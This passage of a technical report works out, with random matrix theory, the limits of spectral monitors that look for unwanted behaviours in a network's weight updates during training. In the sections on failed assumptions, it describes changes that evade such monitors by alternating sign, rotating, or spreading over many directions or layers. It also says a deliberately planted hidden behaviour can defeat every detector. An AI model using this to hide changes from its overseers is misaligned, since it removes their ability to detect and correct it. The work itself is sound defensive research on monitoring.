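At half the threshold strength, 32σ, even the best possible test is close to useless. Detection with high probability requires a signal extremely close to the threshold. Onatski and colleagues wrote that such detection is "quite possible" near the threshold, which is true in the limit. With σ unknown, their formula gives a power of 50% only at x = 0.998, and 90% only when x is within about 0.00000001 of 1.

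In the table's last two rows, the signal is inside the critical window of a 4,096 by 4,096 layer, where the largest singular value already carries some information and the limiting formulas do not strictly apply. By Bloemendal and Virág's measure of the window's width, the layer would need to be about 30,000 by 30,000 for a signal with x = 0.9 to fall outside the window, and about 32 million by 32 million for x = 0.99.

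A monitor that tests repeatedly also needs a false alarm rate below 5%. At 0.1%, the best power with σ unknown drops to 0.01 for x = 0.9 and 0.04 for x = 0.99. The older, more pessimistic conclusion is therefore nearly correct in practice for a single matrix.

El Alaoui and Jordan's result also depends on the prior, the assumed distribution of the signal's two directions, u and v. They assume independent entries, scaled to variance 1, that never exceed K_u and K_v in size, and their proof works when K_u⁴K_v⁴x < 1. The proof reaches the threshold only if every entry is +1 or −1 with equal probability, which makes both bounds 1. If the entries are spread uniformly over an interval, each bound is √3 and the proof stops at x = 1/81. The result probably holds over a wider range of x, though they expect that range to end short of the threshold for some priors. Onatski and colleagues' formula for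 known σ implies the same sum of errors, up to the threshold, when v is equally likely to point in any direction and the samples contain normally distributed amounts of it.

### Where in the spectrum the information lies

The likelihood ratio turns out to depend on the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_d almost entirely through one number,

ln(z − λ₁) + ln(z − λ₂) + … + ln(z − λ_d), with z = (1 + h)(c + h)/h.

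This z is where the outlier formula would put the top eigenvalue if h were above the threshold. Below the threshold there is no eigenvalue at z, but the bulk as a whole is shifted very slightly towards it, which makes the sum slightly smaller than the Marchenko–Pastur law predicts. Every eigenvalue contributes only a little to this evidence.

Expanding the logarithm shows which features of the spectrum matter. With σ known,

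V = x/2 + x²/4 + x³/6 + …

The term x/2 comes from the sum of the eigenvalues. With 1,000 dimensions, 4,000 samples and h = 0.354 (so that x = 0.5), the signal raises the expected sum from 1,000 to 1,000.354, while noise makes the sum fluctuate with a standard deviation of √(2c), or 0.71. The signal therefore moves the sum by half a standard deviation, and the square of one half is x/2. But an error of 0.035% in σ² would move the sum just as far, which is why x/2 drops out of V when σ is unknown. Few people who train neural networks know σ² to within 0.035%.

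The next term, x²/4, comes from the spread of the eigenvalues, which John's test measures. The remaining terms reflect finer details of the bulk's shape. The sum and the spread account for 90% of V at x = 0.5 but only about a third at x = 0.99, so John's test is much weaker than the best test near the threshold.

*Signal Detection in High Dimension* (Onatski, Moreira and Hallin, 2014) shows that evidence from several perpendicular signals can add up even when all of them are below the threshold. For r signals of equal strength, V is r² times as large as for one, because they all shift the same overall features of the spectrum in the same direction. Increasing the number of signals from one to four, each with x = 0.5, raises the best power from 0.15 to 0.76 if we know σ, and from 0.09 to 0.34 if we don't. A behaviour that training spreads over several faint directions may therefore be easier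 to notice than any one of those directions alone.

Evidence also accumulates across layers. If their noise is independent, their values of ln L add, as do their values of V. Suppose a change affects one matrix in each of 32 layers, with x = 0.5 in every one. The best combined test then has a power of 0.95 if σ is known, up from 0.15 for a single layer, and just over 0.5 if σ is unknown, up from 0.09. This is the best case for monitoring below the threshold, but it relies on an accurate model of the noise. A small error that recurs in every layer adds up just as a signal does. Ordinary learning also shifts the bulk, and an alarm based on the bulk gives researchers no direction to examine to distinguish that shift from the change they are monitoring for.

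*Testing in High-Dimensional Spiked Models* (Johnstone and Onatski, 2015) extended the analysis to six classical problems, including a fixed signal matrix added to noise, as in our model of a layer, and the comparison of data with a noise-only set. In most of them, the power envelope rises very slowly at first and then steeply just before the threshold. The envelope rises sooner, however, when the noise has to be learned from a reference run and the noise-only samples do not greatly outnumber the dimensions. The full set of eigenvalues might then be useful far below the threshold. The threshold is also much higher in that case, as Nadakuditi and Silverstein's formula shows, so a wider range of signal strengths falls below it.

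### Using more than the eigenvalues

Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for a signal in the top eigenvalue and eigenvector of a covariance matrix. Perry and colleagues asked when PCA's threshold is optimal, meaning that no test achieves strong detection below it.

If the noise is Gaussian and v is equally likely to point in any direction, PCA is optimal. Rotating the data changes the eigenvectors but not the eigenvalues, so when all directions are equally likely, the eigenvectors contain no evidence. In 2014, Onatski and colleagues derived a power envelope, an upper limit on the power of every test whose outcome stays the same when the data are rotated. Perry and colleagues proved that, for symmetric matrices with Gaussian noise, no test that uses only eigenvalues achieves strong detection below the threshold, whatever the prior. To do better, a test has to use information about the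 noise or the direction that the eigenvalues do not reflect.

Some signals below the threshold can be detected when the noise is not Gaussian. PCA alone can't exploit the shape of the noise distribution, because the eigenvalues of a large noise matrix behave the same way for almost any distribution of its entries. Applying a function f to each entry before computing the spectrum makes the shape useful. The signal changes a noise entry w only by a tiny amount s, so f(w + s) is approximately f(w) + s·f′(w). The new noise is f(w), and the signal is multiplied by the average slope of f. The best choice is f = −p′/p, where p is the probability density of the noise. This lowers the threshold from 1 to 1/√F, where F is the Fisher information, which equals 1 for Gaussian noise of variance 1 and is larger for any other noise with that variance.

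For example, if the noise follows Student's t-distribution with five degrees of freedom, which produces large values more often than a Gaussian does, then F = 1.25 and the threshold falls by about 11%. The function replaces each entry w, in units of σ, with a multiple of w/(3 + w²). An entry of 5σ then counts for less than an entry of 1σ. This is sensible because an entry that large is almost all noise. The method is fast, and a reference run with millions of weights provides plenty of data for estimating p.

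Structure in the signal's direction can also help. But knowing that every entry of v is +1/√n or −1/√n does not lower the threshold in the symmetric Gaussian model, a result Perry and colleagues call perhaps surprising. Above the threshold, that knowledge does allow a more accurate estimate of v than PCA gives.

Sparsity can make a signal detectable below the threshold. A direction is sparse if most of its entries are zero. If only 5% of the entries of v are nonzero, the signal vvᵀ occupies 0.25% of the matrix, and each entry it touches changes by 20 times as much as it would if the signal were spread evenly. This concentration doesn't affect the eigenvalues, because their distribution depends only on the length of v, but a test that looks for a small block of unusually large changes can exploit it. *Fundamental limits of detection in the spiked Wigner model* shows that, for directions whose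 nonzero entries are all of equal size with random signs, strong detection below the BBP threshold is possible when fewer than about 9.2% of the entries are nonzero and impossible when more are.

### What is possible and what is computable

But nobody knows how to carry out that test quickly. The obvious approach is to try every possible set of nonzero entries. A direction with 1,000 entries, 50 of them nonzero, has about 10⁸⁵ possible sets, before considering the signs. In 2015, Thibault Lesieur, Florent Krzakala and Lenka Zdeborová conjectured that no polynomial-time algorithm, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the matrix size, can detect such a signal below the BBP threshold, whatever fraction of the entries is nonzero.

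This difference between what unlimited computation could detect and what any known fast algorithm can detect is called a computational gap. In *Optimality and Sub-optimality of PCA for Spiked Random Matrices and Synchronization*, Perry, Wein and colleagues (2016) found evidence of another such gap when the data vary less than the noise along a direction v. They showed that a test can succeed even when no eigenvalue separates from the bulk, if the entries of v are all of equal size with random signs and there are at least about 0.7 dimensions per sample. In 1,000 dimensions, a search for the sign pattern along which the samples vary least would have to consider 2¹⁰⁰⁰ patterns. No known efficient algorithm closes the gap, but they described it as conjectural because they had no proof that none exists.

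For a spectral monitor, the BBP threshold is therefore a better practical guide than the theory of ideal tests suggests. Transforming the entries can lower the threshold with little computation if the noise is far from Gaussian, and pooling many layers can give an early but unspecific warning. To get the large gains from sparsity, a developer would have to know what kind of structure an unwanted direction has and then find an algorithm that is not yet known. All of these results assume that the signal arises by chance, but someone who deliberately plants a hidden behaviour can in principle do so in a way that leaves every detector incomplete.

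## How do window length and model size change the limit?

The smallest change that produces an outlier, as a share of the noise, falls slowly as the window gets longer or the model gets larger, in inverse proportion to the fourth root of each. Knowing something about the change in advance lowers the limit far more. The thresholds below are calculated, not measured on real networks, and assume as before that the noise is uniform and independent, including between successive updates.

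### The fourth-root law

Suppose that a behaviour adds the same vector, of length a and direction v, to each of the L updates in a window. The rest of each update is noise with standard deviation σ in each of the p weights. The window matrix is then

X = a√L · uvᵀ + E,

where u is a list of L equal entries, 1/√L, and E is the noise. This is the single-layer model again, with strength θ = a√L and an L by p matrix. By the result of Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi, an outlier appears when a√L exceeds σ(pL)^(1/4), which means

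a > σ(p/L)^(1/4).

In Xu's network, with p ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ and L = 10, a has to exceed 63σ. The noise in a single update is much longer than that. Its norm, the length of the whole noise vector, is about σ√p, or 12,650σ. Dividing the threshold by this norm gives

a / (σ√p) > (pL)^(−1/4),

which is 1/200, or 0.5%. A change of this size, spread evenly over the network, moves each weight by 1/200 of the noise in that weight. *Spectral Edge Dynamics* has the same formula with L − 1 in place of L, although Xu considers the threshold irrelevant in large models.

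Halving the limit to 0.25% takes a window 16 times as long, or 160 updates. Reaching 0.1% takes 6,250 updates.

The fourth root comes from the inner products in the Gram matrix XXᵀ. The constant change adds a² to every entry, producing an eigenvalue of La². The noise adds about pσ² to every diagonal entry, which raises all the eigenvalues equally and so doesn't hide the change. The noise also adds a random amount of typical size σ²√p to each entry, and an L by L symmetric matrix of these amounts has a BBP threshold of σ²√(pL). The change therefore stands out when La² exceeds σ²√(pL). As the window gets longer, the left side grows in proportion to L and the right side in proportion to √L, so the smallest detectable a² falls as 1/√L and the smallest detectable a falls as 1/L^(1/4).

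A change of fixed length is harder to detect in a larger network. If a network has 100 times as many weights, with the same noise in each, the noise norm grows tenfold and the smallest detectable a grows from 63σ to 200σ. As a share of the noise norm, however, the limit falls from 0.5% to 0.16%. Larger models are easier to monitor only if a behaviour's contribution to each update grows faster than p^(1/4).

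Spacing checkpoints further apart also makes a constant change easier to detect. Xu's rows are 200 training steps apart. Over 200 steps, a constant change adds up to 200a, while the noise grows by a factor of √200, about 14. For the same 2,000 steps of training, ten rows of 200 steps each have a threshold 3.8 times lower than 2,000 rows of one step each. One-step rows preserve more of the timing, but they also make the list u longer, which allows many more patterns over time, and noise can match some of them by chance.

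### A gradual transition in short windows

The limit still applies to Xu's window, even though its ratio of dimensions to samples is only 6 × 10⁻⁸. *Spiked Singular Values and Vectors under Extreme Aspect Ratios* (2021) shows that the BBP transition still occurs in very elongated matrices, on a finer scale that depends on the aspect ratio. The fourth-root law describes that scale. According to *Fluctuations of sample eigenvalues in a spiked covariance model with Haar-rotated spikes*, there is no threshold for spikes of fixed strength when the ratio goes to zero, because they all produce outliers. A spike of fixed strength is a change that makes up a fixed share of each update, such as 10%.

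With ten updates, though, 0.5% is the middle of a gradual transition, which runs from about 0.37% to at least 0.6% by Bloemendal and Virág's measure of the critical window. The transition is gradual because the relevant noise matrix is only 10 by 10, and adding weights does not enlarge it.

In units where the BBP threshold is 1 and the noise edge is 2, the Tracy–Widom distribution gives the largest eigenvalue of pure noise a standard deviation of 0.27 for L = 10. To keep false alarms to 1%, the alarm level has to be about 2.4. A change has to be about 0.7% of the noise norm to trigger the alarm half the time, and just over 0.8% to trigger it 95% of the time. These figures are rough because the formulas are meant for large matrices and this one is very small.

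### Timing without direction

An outlier in a window gives good information about when a change was present but very little about which weights it affected. *Spiked Singular Values and Vectors under Extreme Aspect Ratios* proves that the top singular vector along the longer side of the matrix, which for a window is the space of weights, is asymptotically uncorrelated with the signal.

For L = 10, a change of 1% of the noise norm is twice the threshold. The overlap formulas give 0.94 for u, the pattern over time, but only 0.0009 for v, the direction in weight space, so the estimated direction is at an angle of 88° to the true one. A better method would not do much better with ten updates, because even the ideal weighted average of them is 99.9% noise by squared length. An overlap of one half for v requires La² to equal pσ², which for this change means 10,000 updates.

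### What prior knowledge is worth

The spectrum of a window can reveal a change with any pattern over time and any direction. More restrictive assumptions lower the limit.

Suppose first that the change lies in one layer, is low-rank there and keeps the same sign. A monitor can then add up the L updates and compute the singular values of that layer's total change. The signal in the sum has strength La, while the noise in each weight grows only to σ√L. For an m by n layer, the threshold is

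a > σ(mn)^(1/4) / √L.

For a layer of 1,024 by 1,024 weights and L = 10, this limit is 10σ, or 0.08% of the whole network's noise norm. Part of the improvement over 63σ comes from leaving out the other 159 million weights, since a window containing only this layer would have a threshold of 18σ. The rest, from 18σ to 10σ, comes from summing, and it grows with L because the sum's limit falls as L^(−1/2) while the window's threshold falls as L^(−1/4).

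Now suppose the developer knows v, perhaps from a weight vector for a known trait. The inner product of v with each update equals a plus noise of standard deviation σ, however many weights the network has. Averaging over the L updates in the window reduces the standard deviation to σ/√L. The change therefore equals one standard deviation of the averaged noise when a = σ/√L. This is (pL)^(−1/2) of the norm of the noise in a single update, or 1 part in 40,000.

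| Statistic | Limit on a, L = 10 | Share of noise norm, L = 10 | Share of noise norm, L = 160 | Growth of the limit on a with model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrum of the window, all weights | 63σ | 0.5% | 0.25% | p^(1/4) |
| Singular values of the sum, one 1,024 by 1,024 layer | 10σ | 0.08% | 0.02% | (mn)^(1/4) |
| Projection onto a known direction | 0.32σ | 0.0025% | 0.0006% | none |

The last row gives a scale rather than a threshold because there is no phase transition when the direction is known. For a test with a 1% false alarm rate to catch 99% of changes, a must be 4.7 times that scale, about 1.5σ or 1 part in 8,600.

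Knowing the direction only roughly is still valuable. If the developer's guess has a cosine of 0.05 with the true direction, the two are 87° apart and the guess captures only a twentieth of a. The same reliable test then needs a to be 29σ, which is still less than half the window's threshold. (A random guess in this network typically has a cosine of 0.00008, which is useless.)

### When the assumptions fail

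Each extra assumption about the change creates another way for the monitor to miss it. If the behaviour pushes the weights one way in half the updates and the opposite way in the other half, the sum is zero, but the window's spectrum is unaffected because the entries of u can have either sign. With a known direction, the monitor can sum the squares of the inner products instead of the inner products. The signs then don't matter, but the limit becomes roughly σ(2/L)^(1/4), which again falls only as the fourth root of L.

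Rotation also raises the window's threshold. If v turns steadily through 180° over the window, half the signal's squared strength moves to a second singular value, which raises the window's threshold by 41%, while the sum's threshold rises by 57%. After a full turn, the signal cancels in the sum, but the window's threshold is still only 41% higher than without rotation. If every update adds the change in a new, unrelated direction, the signal doesn't accumulate in either statistic.

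Spreading a change over many directions within a layer makes it harder to detect in the sum but not in the window. The monitor flattens the change into a single vector, so a constant change of any rank still produces one singular value in the window. In the layer's own matrix, a change spread evenly over r directions has singular values smaller by a factor of √r. With ten updates, a window of that layer alone is more sensitive than the sum once r reaches 4. Spreading the change across layers also raises the sum's threshold. For an even spread over 32 layers, the increase is a factor of 5.7, because each layer's share is a/√32.

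Forner, Maloney and Rosenow (2025), in *BBP Phase Transition for an Extensive Number of Outliers*, studied signals whose rank grows in proportion to the size of the matrix. Such a signal shifts the edges of the bulk. They found that, between the fixed-rank and proportional-rank cases, the critical strength scales as the one-third power of the ratio of the signal's rank to the matrix's width. A threshold that assumes an unchanged bulk is therefore unreliable when training spreads a behaviour over a substantial fraction of a layer's directions.

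Testing many layers at once has a smaller effect on the limit. Keeping the overall false alarm rate at 1% across 200 matrices requires a rate of 0.005% in each. For a 1,024 by 1,024 layer, this raises the signal strength needed for a 50% detection rate by only about 6%, because pure noise very rarely produces a very high top singular value. Testing 1,000 known directions instead of one raises the strength needed for a 99% detection rate by about 40%.

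### Deciding after every update

A monitor in use receives updates one at a time and can raise an alarm after any of them. Statisticians call detecting a change in this setting sequential or quickest change detection, and the field began in industrial quality control. They usually measure false alarms by the average run length, the mean number of samples before an alarm when nothing has changed.

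In *Sequential Subspace Changepoint Detection*, Xie, Xie and Moustakides (2018) applied this approach to the spiked covariance model. Each sample contains d numbers with noise of variance 1, and at an unknown time a spike of strength h appears along a fixed direction u. They measured the worst-case detection delay over all possible change times and all possible data before the change.

The best possible procedure, if we know u and h, is CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), which E. S. Page introduced in 1954. It keeps a running total of the evidence for a change and resets the total to zero whenever it becomes negative. For the spiked model, each new sample x adds

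(uᵀx)² − (1 + 1/h) log(1 + h)

to the total, and the alarm sounds when the total reaches a fixed level. With h = 1, the amount subtracted is 1.39. The average of (uᵀx)² is 1 before the change and 2 afterwards, so the total tends to fall by 0.39 per sample before the change and to rise by 0.61 per sample after it. The resets prevent a long uneventful period from building up a negative total that would delay a later alarm.

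For a long average run length γ, Xie, Moustakides and Xie (2018), in *First-Order Optimal Sequential Subspace Change-Point Detection*, give the delay of exact CUSUM as approximately

2 log γ / (h − log(1 + h)).

With h = 1 and one false alarm per 10,000 samples, the delay is about 60 samples. Allowing only one false alarm per million raises it to 90, so making false alarms 100 times rarer lengthens the delay by only half. Detecting fainter changes takes much longer. For small h, the formula becomes 4 log γ / h², so halving the strength quadruples the delay.

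The same theory covers a constant change in a known direction. Malinas, Song and colleagues (2025), in *High-Dimensional Sequential Change Detection*, restate the general rule that the delay is log γ divided by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average evidence per sample after the change. For a change of size a, the divergence is a²/(2σ²), so the delay is 2σ² log γ / a². At one false alarm per 10,000 updates (γ = 10,000), a change with a = σ, which is 1/12,650 of the noise norm in Xu's network, would take about 18 updates to detect. CUSUM needs no choice of window length because its resets in effect set the start of the window.

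### Learning the direction during monitoring

A monitor for unanticipated behaviour has to work without u. The simplest one computes the largest eigenvalue of the last L samples each time a new sample arrives, and raises an alarm when the eigenvalue exceeds a fixed threshold.

Setting that level is harder than for a single matrix, because neighbouring windows share most of their samples. *Sequential detection of low-rank changes using extreme eigenvalues* (Xie and Xie, 2017) compared two formulas with simulations for d = 10 and L = 200. For an average run length of 5,000, the simulated level was 1.633. The Tracy–Widom formula, which treats the windows as independent, gave 1.738, and a formula that allows for the overlap gave 1.699. The simulated level for a run length of 50,000 was only 1.722, so a monitor that used the Tracy–Widom level for 5,000 would give false alarms less than a tenth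 as often as intended. It would also miss some real changes or detect them later.

The window length limits both sensitivity and speed. If j of the L updates in a network's window contain a constant change, the change has strength a√j, so an outlier requires

j > σ²√(pL) / a².

In Xu's network, a change of 1% of the noise norm must be in 3 updates to produce an outlier if the window holds 10 updates, and in about 10 if it holds 160. A change of 0.3% never produces an outlier in the shorter window, but it does in the longer one after about 111 updates. Developers who don't know how faint the change will be therefore have reason to run several window lengths at once. Even with the best window for each strength a, the number of updates required grows as 1/a⁴, compared with 1/a² when the direction of the change is known.

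Xie and colleagues proposed a hybrid called Subspace-CUSUM. It keeps CUSUM's running total but replaces u with an estimate, the top eigenvector of the L samples that follow the one being tested. Using later samples keeps the estimate independent of the tested sample but adds L to the delay.

Of the three procedures simulated with d = 5, h = 1 and L = 20, exact CUSUM had the shortest delay, as theory requires. Subspace-CUSUM was always faster than the largest-eigenvalue rule, and its advantage grew with the average run length. The paper warns that careless simulations can make the largest-eigenvalue rule appear to beat exact CUSUM, which is impossible when delay is measured in the worst case. This happens when noise from before the change is already in the window and helps push the eigenvalue over the alarm level.

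A longer window gives a better estimate of the direction but adds to the delay. The best length is approximately

√(log γ) · √(2(d − 1)) / (h − log(1 + h)).

For d = 5 and h = 1, this window is 28 samples long at a run length of 10,000 and 34 at a million. When Xie and colleagues searched all lengths from 1 to 50 in simulations, the best length also increased with the run length. They proved that with this choice of window, the ratio of Subspace-CUSUM's delay to exact CUSUM's tends to 1 as the run length γ grows. But the relative difference shrinks only as √((d − 1)/log γ). With a thousand dimensions, the two delays would be close only if false alarms were much rarer than one in e¹⁰⁰⁰ samples, so the theorem gives no practical assurance for a neural network's updates.

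### Two conditions on the window

Xie and Xie derived a minimum window length directly from the BBP threshold. An outlier requires h > √(d/L), so L must be at least d/h². The analysis of Subspace-CUSUM gives a different condition,

L > (d − 1)(1 + h) / h².

The two conditions nearly agree when h is small but differ when it is large. In the five-dimensional simulations with h = 1, the BBP condition requires 5 samples and the other requires more than 8.

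The two conditions give very different windows for raw weight updates. In Xu's network, d = 1.6 × 10⁸, so the noise along any one direction is much smaller than the noise norm. If a is 0.5% of the noise norm, then h = a²/σ² is about 4,000. The BBP condition then gives a window of 10 updates, and the Subspace-CUSUM condition gives 40,000.

The longer window is needed to estimate the direction well, as the overlap calculation also showed, but not to detect the change. Xie and colleagues derived their condition from an approximation that assumes a small error in the estimated direction, and they suggest calibrating the procedure by simulation for shorter windows. With a change of 1% of the noise norm and a window of ten updates, the estimated direction has a cosine of only 0.03 with the true one. But the change is 126σ long, so a fresh update still has an average component of 3.9σ along the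 estimate. Without a change, that component would average zero, with a standard deviation of σ. A nearly perpendicular estimate can therefore confirm that a change is persistent. The calculation also takes little computation, since it needs only the inner products between updates.

### Sequential results from 2025 and 2026

Recent methods relax some of these assumptions, though none can be applied to raw weight updates without modification. Malinas and colleagues analysed a version of CUSUM that estimates all the parameters of the change from a sliding window about as long as the number of dimensions. Error in those estimates reduces the evidence each new sample provides, and if it cancels half of that evidence, the detection delay doubles. They also found how to correct the estimated eigenvalues to minimise this loss. For Xu's network, a window of comparable length would contain on the order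 of a hundred million updates.

*A grid-based methodology for fast online changepoint detection* (2025) covers changes of any form in a covariance matrix. The required signal strength and the detection delay both grow linearly with the dimension, which may be unacceptable in high dimensions, according to the paper's supplement. The paper also offers a variant for changes that affect only a few coordinates, which uses an approximation because the exact calculation is computationally intractable.

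In *A spectral approach for online covariance change point detection*, Bao, Cheong and colleagues (2026) use the whole spectrum instead of the largest eigenvalue. They multiply the covariance matrix of new samples by the inverse of the covariance matrix of a reference sample. They then apply a smooth function to every eigenvalue of the product, add up the results, and run a CUSUM on how this sum changes with each new sample. In simulations with 50 dimensions, their method detected a 10% rise in all variances after an average of 82 samples, compared with 127 and 402 for two earlier methods.

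The method is much less suited to detecting a single new direction. Its guarantees about delay require a change in the average variance, or in the average of the squared eigenvalues, that does not vanish as the dimension grows. One spike of fixed strength changes both averages by amounts that do vanish. The simulations support this. With 100 dimensions, a 50% rise in all variances took 9.9 samples to detect. Adding extra variance of 2 in each of five directions reduced the delay only to 9.5 samples, and doubling that extra variance reduced it to 8.1.

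The reference sample must also contain more samples than there are dimensions, so a developer would first have to reduce each update to a short list of numbers by projecting it onto a few directions. Projecting the updates of Xu's network onto 100 random directions would keep only about 1/1,265 of the length of a change, while the noise in each direction would remain σ. The directions would therefore have to come from prior knowledge, such as reference runs or earlier examples of unwanted behaviour.

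*Monitoring for a Phase Transition in a Time Series of Wigner Matrices* (Dörnemann, Kokoszka and colleagues, 2025) addresses the case of a signal that starts too weak to produce an outlier and later crosses the BBP threshold. The method takes a new symmetric matrix at each step and compares the running average of the largest eigenvalues with their average over a training period that contains no detectable signal. It scales the difference by the fluctuations in the training period, so the user need not know the noise level or how strongly successive matrices depend on each other. The method was tested on noise with strong dependence over time, in matrices as small as 10 by 10, after training periods of 300 to 500 matrices. At a nominal false alarm rate of 5%, the actual rate was between 4.2% and 7.3%.

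In the detection tests, the signal rose from at most 95% of the threshold to at least 105%. After 400 training matrices, the method detected every crossing that occurred within the first 300 steps of monitoring, across 2,000 simulations. A single matrix of 25 or 50 rows could not reliably show a difference this small, but the average over many steps could.

These simulations drew a new random direction for the signal at every step, so both the sum and the window would fail. The method still works because it combines eigenvalues from different steps instead of the matrices, but the signal must exceed the threshold within each matrix. If the same approach carried over to a 1,024 by 1,024 layer, each update would need to contain a change of more than 32σ, however long the monitoring lasted. A constant change of that size would produce an outlier in the sum of just two updates.

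## When during training does a learned direction cross the threshold?

A learned direction has no strength when training starts and then grows, so it can cross the BBP threshold partway through. In the simplest model that researchers have solved exactly, with typical initial weights, it crosses when the network has learned half of what it will learn. In other models, the outlier in the spectrum later disappears, or never appears even though the network has learned the direction.

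### A student that copies one direction

Park, Bocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics*, studied a single layer of weights (the student) learning to copy another (the teacher). The teacher's matrix is uvᵀ, a single direction of strength 1. The student is an m by n matrix W whose initial entries are independent random numbers with variance σ_W²/n, a common scaling for initial weights.

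Gradient descent moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. For squared error and an unlimited supply of Gaussian inputs, the average gradient is W − uvᵀ. A step of size ε therefore takes the student a fraction ε of the way to the teacher:

new W = (1 − ε)W + εuvᵀ.

After t steps the weights are

W_t = qW₀ + (1 − q)uvᵀ, where q = (1 − ε)^t.

Here q is the fraction of the initial random weights that remains, and 1 − q is the fraction of the teacher that the student has learned. This is the familiar signal plus noise, except that training changes both parts. The signal has strength 1 − q, which grows, and the noise in each weight has standard deviation qσ_W/√n, which shrinks. Putting these into the threshold for one layer, θ > σ(mn)^(1/4), gives

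1 − q > qσ_W r^(1/4),

where r = m/n is the layer's shape ratio. The outlier therefore appears when

(1 − ε)^t = 1/(1 + σ_W r^(1/4)).

For a square layer with σ_W = 1 and ε = 0.01, the right side is 1/2, and the learned direction crosses the threshold after about 69 steps.

| Step | Fraction of teacher learned | Bulk edge | Top singular value | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 |
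| 50 | 0.39 | 1.21 | 1.21 | 0 |
| 69 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 80 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| 200 | 0.87 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 0.98 |

The top singular value falls as the outlier emerges and keeps falling until about step 122, but the outlier separates because the bulk edge falls faster. An alarm set to go off when the top singular value rises above a fixed level would miss the outlier's emergence, so the alarm level has to follow the falling bulk edge. The table gives limits for very large layers. In a 1,000 by 1,000 layer, the critical window that Bloemendal and Virág described would run from about step 65 to at least step 73.

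The student's squared error has fallen to a quarter of its initial value at the crossing. A smaller step size delays the crossing but doesn't change how much the student has learned by then, which depends only on σ_W and r. The outlier appears when the student has learned 9% of the teacher if σ_W = 0.1, and 91% if σ_W = 10.

A weak teacher delays the crossing, as large initial weights do. If the teacher has strength k instead of 1, the crossing condition becomes (1 − ε)^t = k/(k + σ_W r^(1/4)). Suppose the teacher combines a wanted skill of strength 1 with an unwanted behaviour of strength 0.1 in a perpendicular direction. The student learns both at the same rate, but the skill produces an outlier after 69 steps and the unwanted behaviour only after about 239, when the student has learned 91% of it.

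### Weights and weight differences

The crossing time applies to the spectrum of the weights themselves. The weight difference behaves differently:

W_t − W₀ = (1 − q)(uvᵀ − W₀).

The factor 1 − q grows during training, but it multiplies signal and noise equally, so the spectrum of the weight difference keeps the same shape. The noise here is the removal of the initial random weights, which happens as fast as the layer learns the teacher. The weight difference has an outlier from the first step if σ_W r^(1/4) is below 1, and otherwise it never has one. For a square layer with σ_W = 0.5, the outlier appears in the weight difference at the first step but in the weights only after 41 steps. With σ_W = 2, it never appears in the weight difference but appears in the weights after 110 steps.

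A window of updates has no crossing time either. Every update is a multiple of uvᵀ − W₀, so the window has exactly one nonzero singular value from start to finish.

A developer who kept a copy of W₀ wouldn't need these spectra, because subtracting qW₀ from W_t leaves (1 − q)uvᵀ, the teacher's direction without any noise, after a single step. The 69-step delay in detecting the teacher therefore applies only to someone who has just the current weights. A monitor of real training usually has earlier checkpoints too, but the noise there comes largely from small batches of data, and this calculation leaves that noise out.

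### Which settings produce an outlier

Park and colleagues also worked out which step sizes produce an outlier after one update. Setting t = 1 in the crossing condition gives a critical step size of σ_W r^(1/4) / (1 + σ_W r^(1/4)), or 0.5 for a square layer with σ_W = 1. They drew a phase diagram showing what happens at each combination of step size and initial weight scale, and named its regions after the phases of magnets.

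In the ferromagnetic region, between the critical step size and ε = 1, an outlier aligned with the teacher appears at once. In the disordered region, below the critical step size, the first update leaves the signal inside the bulk and the crossing comes later. Above ε = 1, in the paramagnetic region, each step overshoots the teacher. Training still converges for step sizes up to 2 and diverges beyond that. A very large step can produce an outlier immediately, but its alignment with the teacher may fade as training continues. (With very large initial weights there is a second disordered region at large step sizes, where the bulk expands and hides the signal.)

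As the initial weights get larger, the critical step size approaches 1 and the ferromagnetic region closes. In simulations with 100 by 200 matrices, the largest eigenvalue stayed at the bulk edge when the step size was below the critical value, and followed the predicted outlier when the step size was above it.

A limited dataset shrinks the ferromagnetic region because chance correlations among the inputs distort the bulk. With one training example per input dimension, an outlier appears after one update only for a limited range of step sizes, and with steps above that range the signal falls back inside the bulk. With ten examples per dimension, the results are close to those for unlimited data.

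### Nonlinear networks

A realistic layer passes its outputs through a nonlinear function, which changes how fast the initial weights shrink and how fast the signal grows. For ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, the first step becomes approximately

new W = (1 − ε/2)W + (ε/4)uvᵀ.

The signal now grows at half the rate at which the old weights shrink. For a square layer with σ_W = 1, the critical step size rises from 0.5 to 1.33, while the step size that removes the bulk completely rises from 1 to 2. The hyperbolic tangent flattens for large inputs, so if the initial weights are large, the gradient is weak and the critical step size is higher than in the linear model. Park and colleagues could calculate these boundaries only for the first step, but in simulations with the hyperbolic tangent, after 75 steps the same boundaries still separated the regions well.

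Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022) proved in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* that the first gradient step on the lower layer of a two-layer network is approximately a rank-one matrix. As *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Spectrum of Learned Features* (2024) restates the result, the weights after the step are W₀ + uvᵀ plus a small remainder, where W₀ is the initial weights. The strength of the spike uvᵀ is proportional to the learning rate, so a large enough step creates an outlier in the spectrum.

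The outlier's direction matches only the linear part of the function the network is learning. If the learning rate stays fixed as the network grows, the improved features still can't outperform the best linear model of the inputs, but if the rate grows with the square root of the number of neurons, they can for some functions. *A Theory of Non-Linear Feature Learning with One Gradient Step* (2023) found that the step size also determines how many outliers appear in the matrix of the hidden layer's outputs. These proofs assume Gaussian inputs and cover the first step, when the weights are still random, so they don't cover behaviour that a trained model acquires later.

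Wang, Engel and colleagues (2023), in *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks*, tracked the spectrum through full training. They trained copies of a network with 1,000 inputs, 1,500 hidden neurons and one output on 2,000 synthetic examples. Stochastic gradient descent, which uses a small batch of examples at each step, produced an outlier when the learning rate was large, and the network then explained 76% of the variance in the test data. With a small learning rate, the spectrum hardly changed and no outlier appeared, but the network still explained 61%, so a network can learn much of a task without producing an outlier in its weights. Wang and colleagues proved that full-batch gradient descent with a small enough learning rate, on a wide enough network, changes the weights too little in total, compared with the initial weights, to alter the bulk of the spectrum.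 The proof does not rule out outliers.

### A test on photographs

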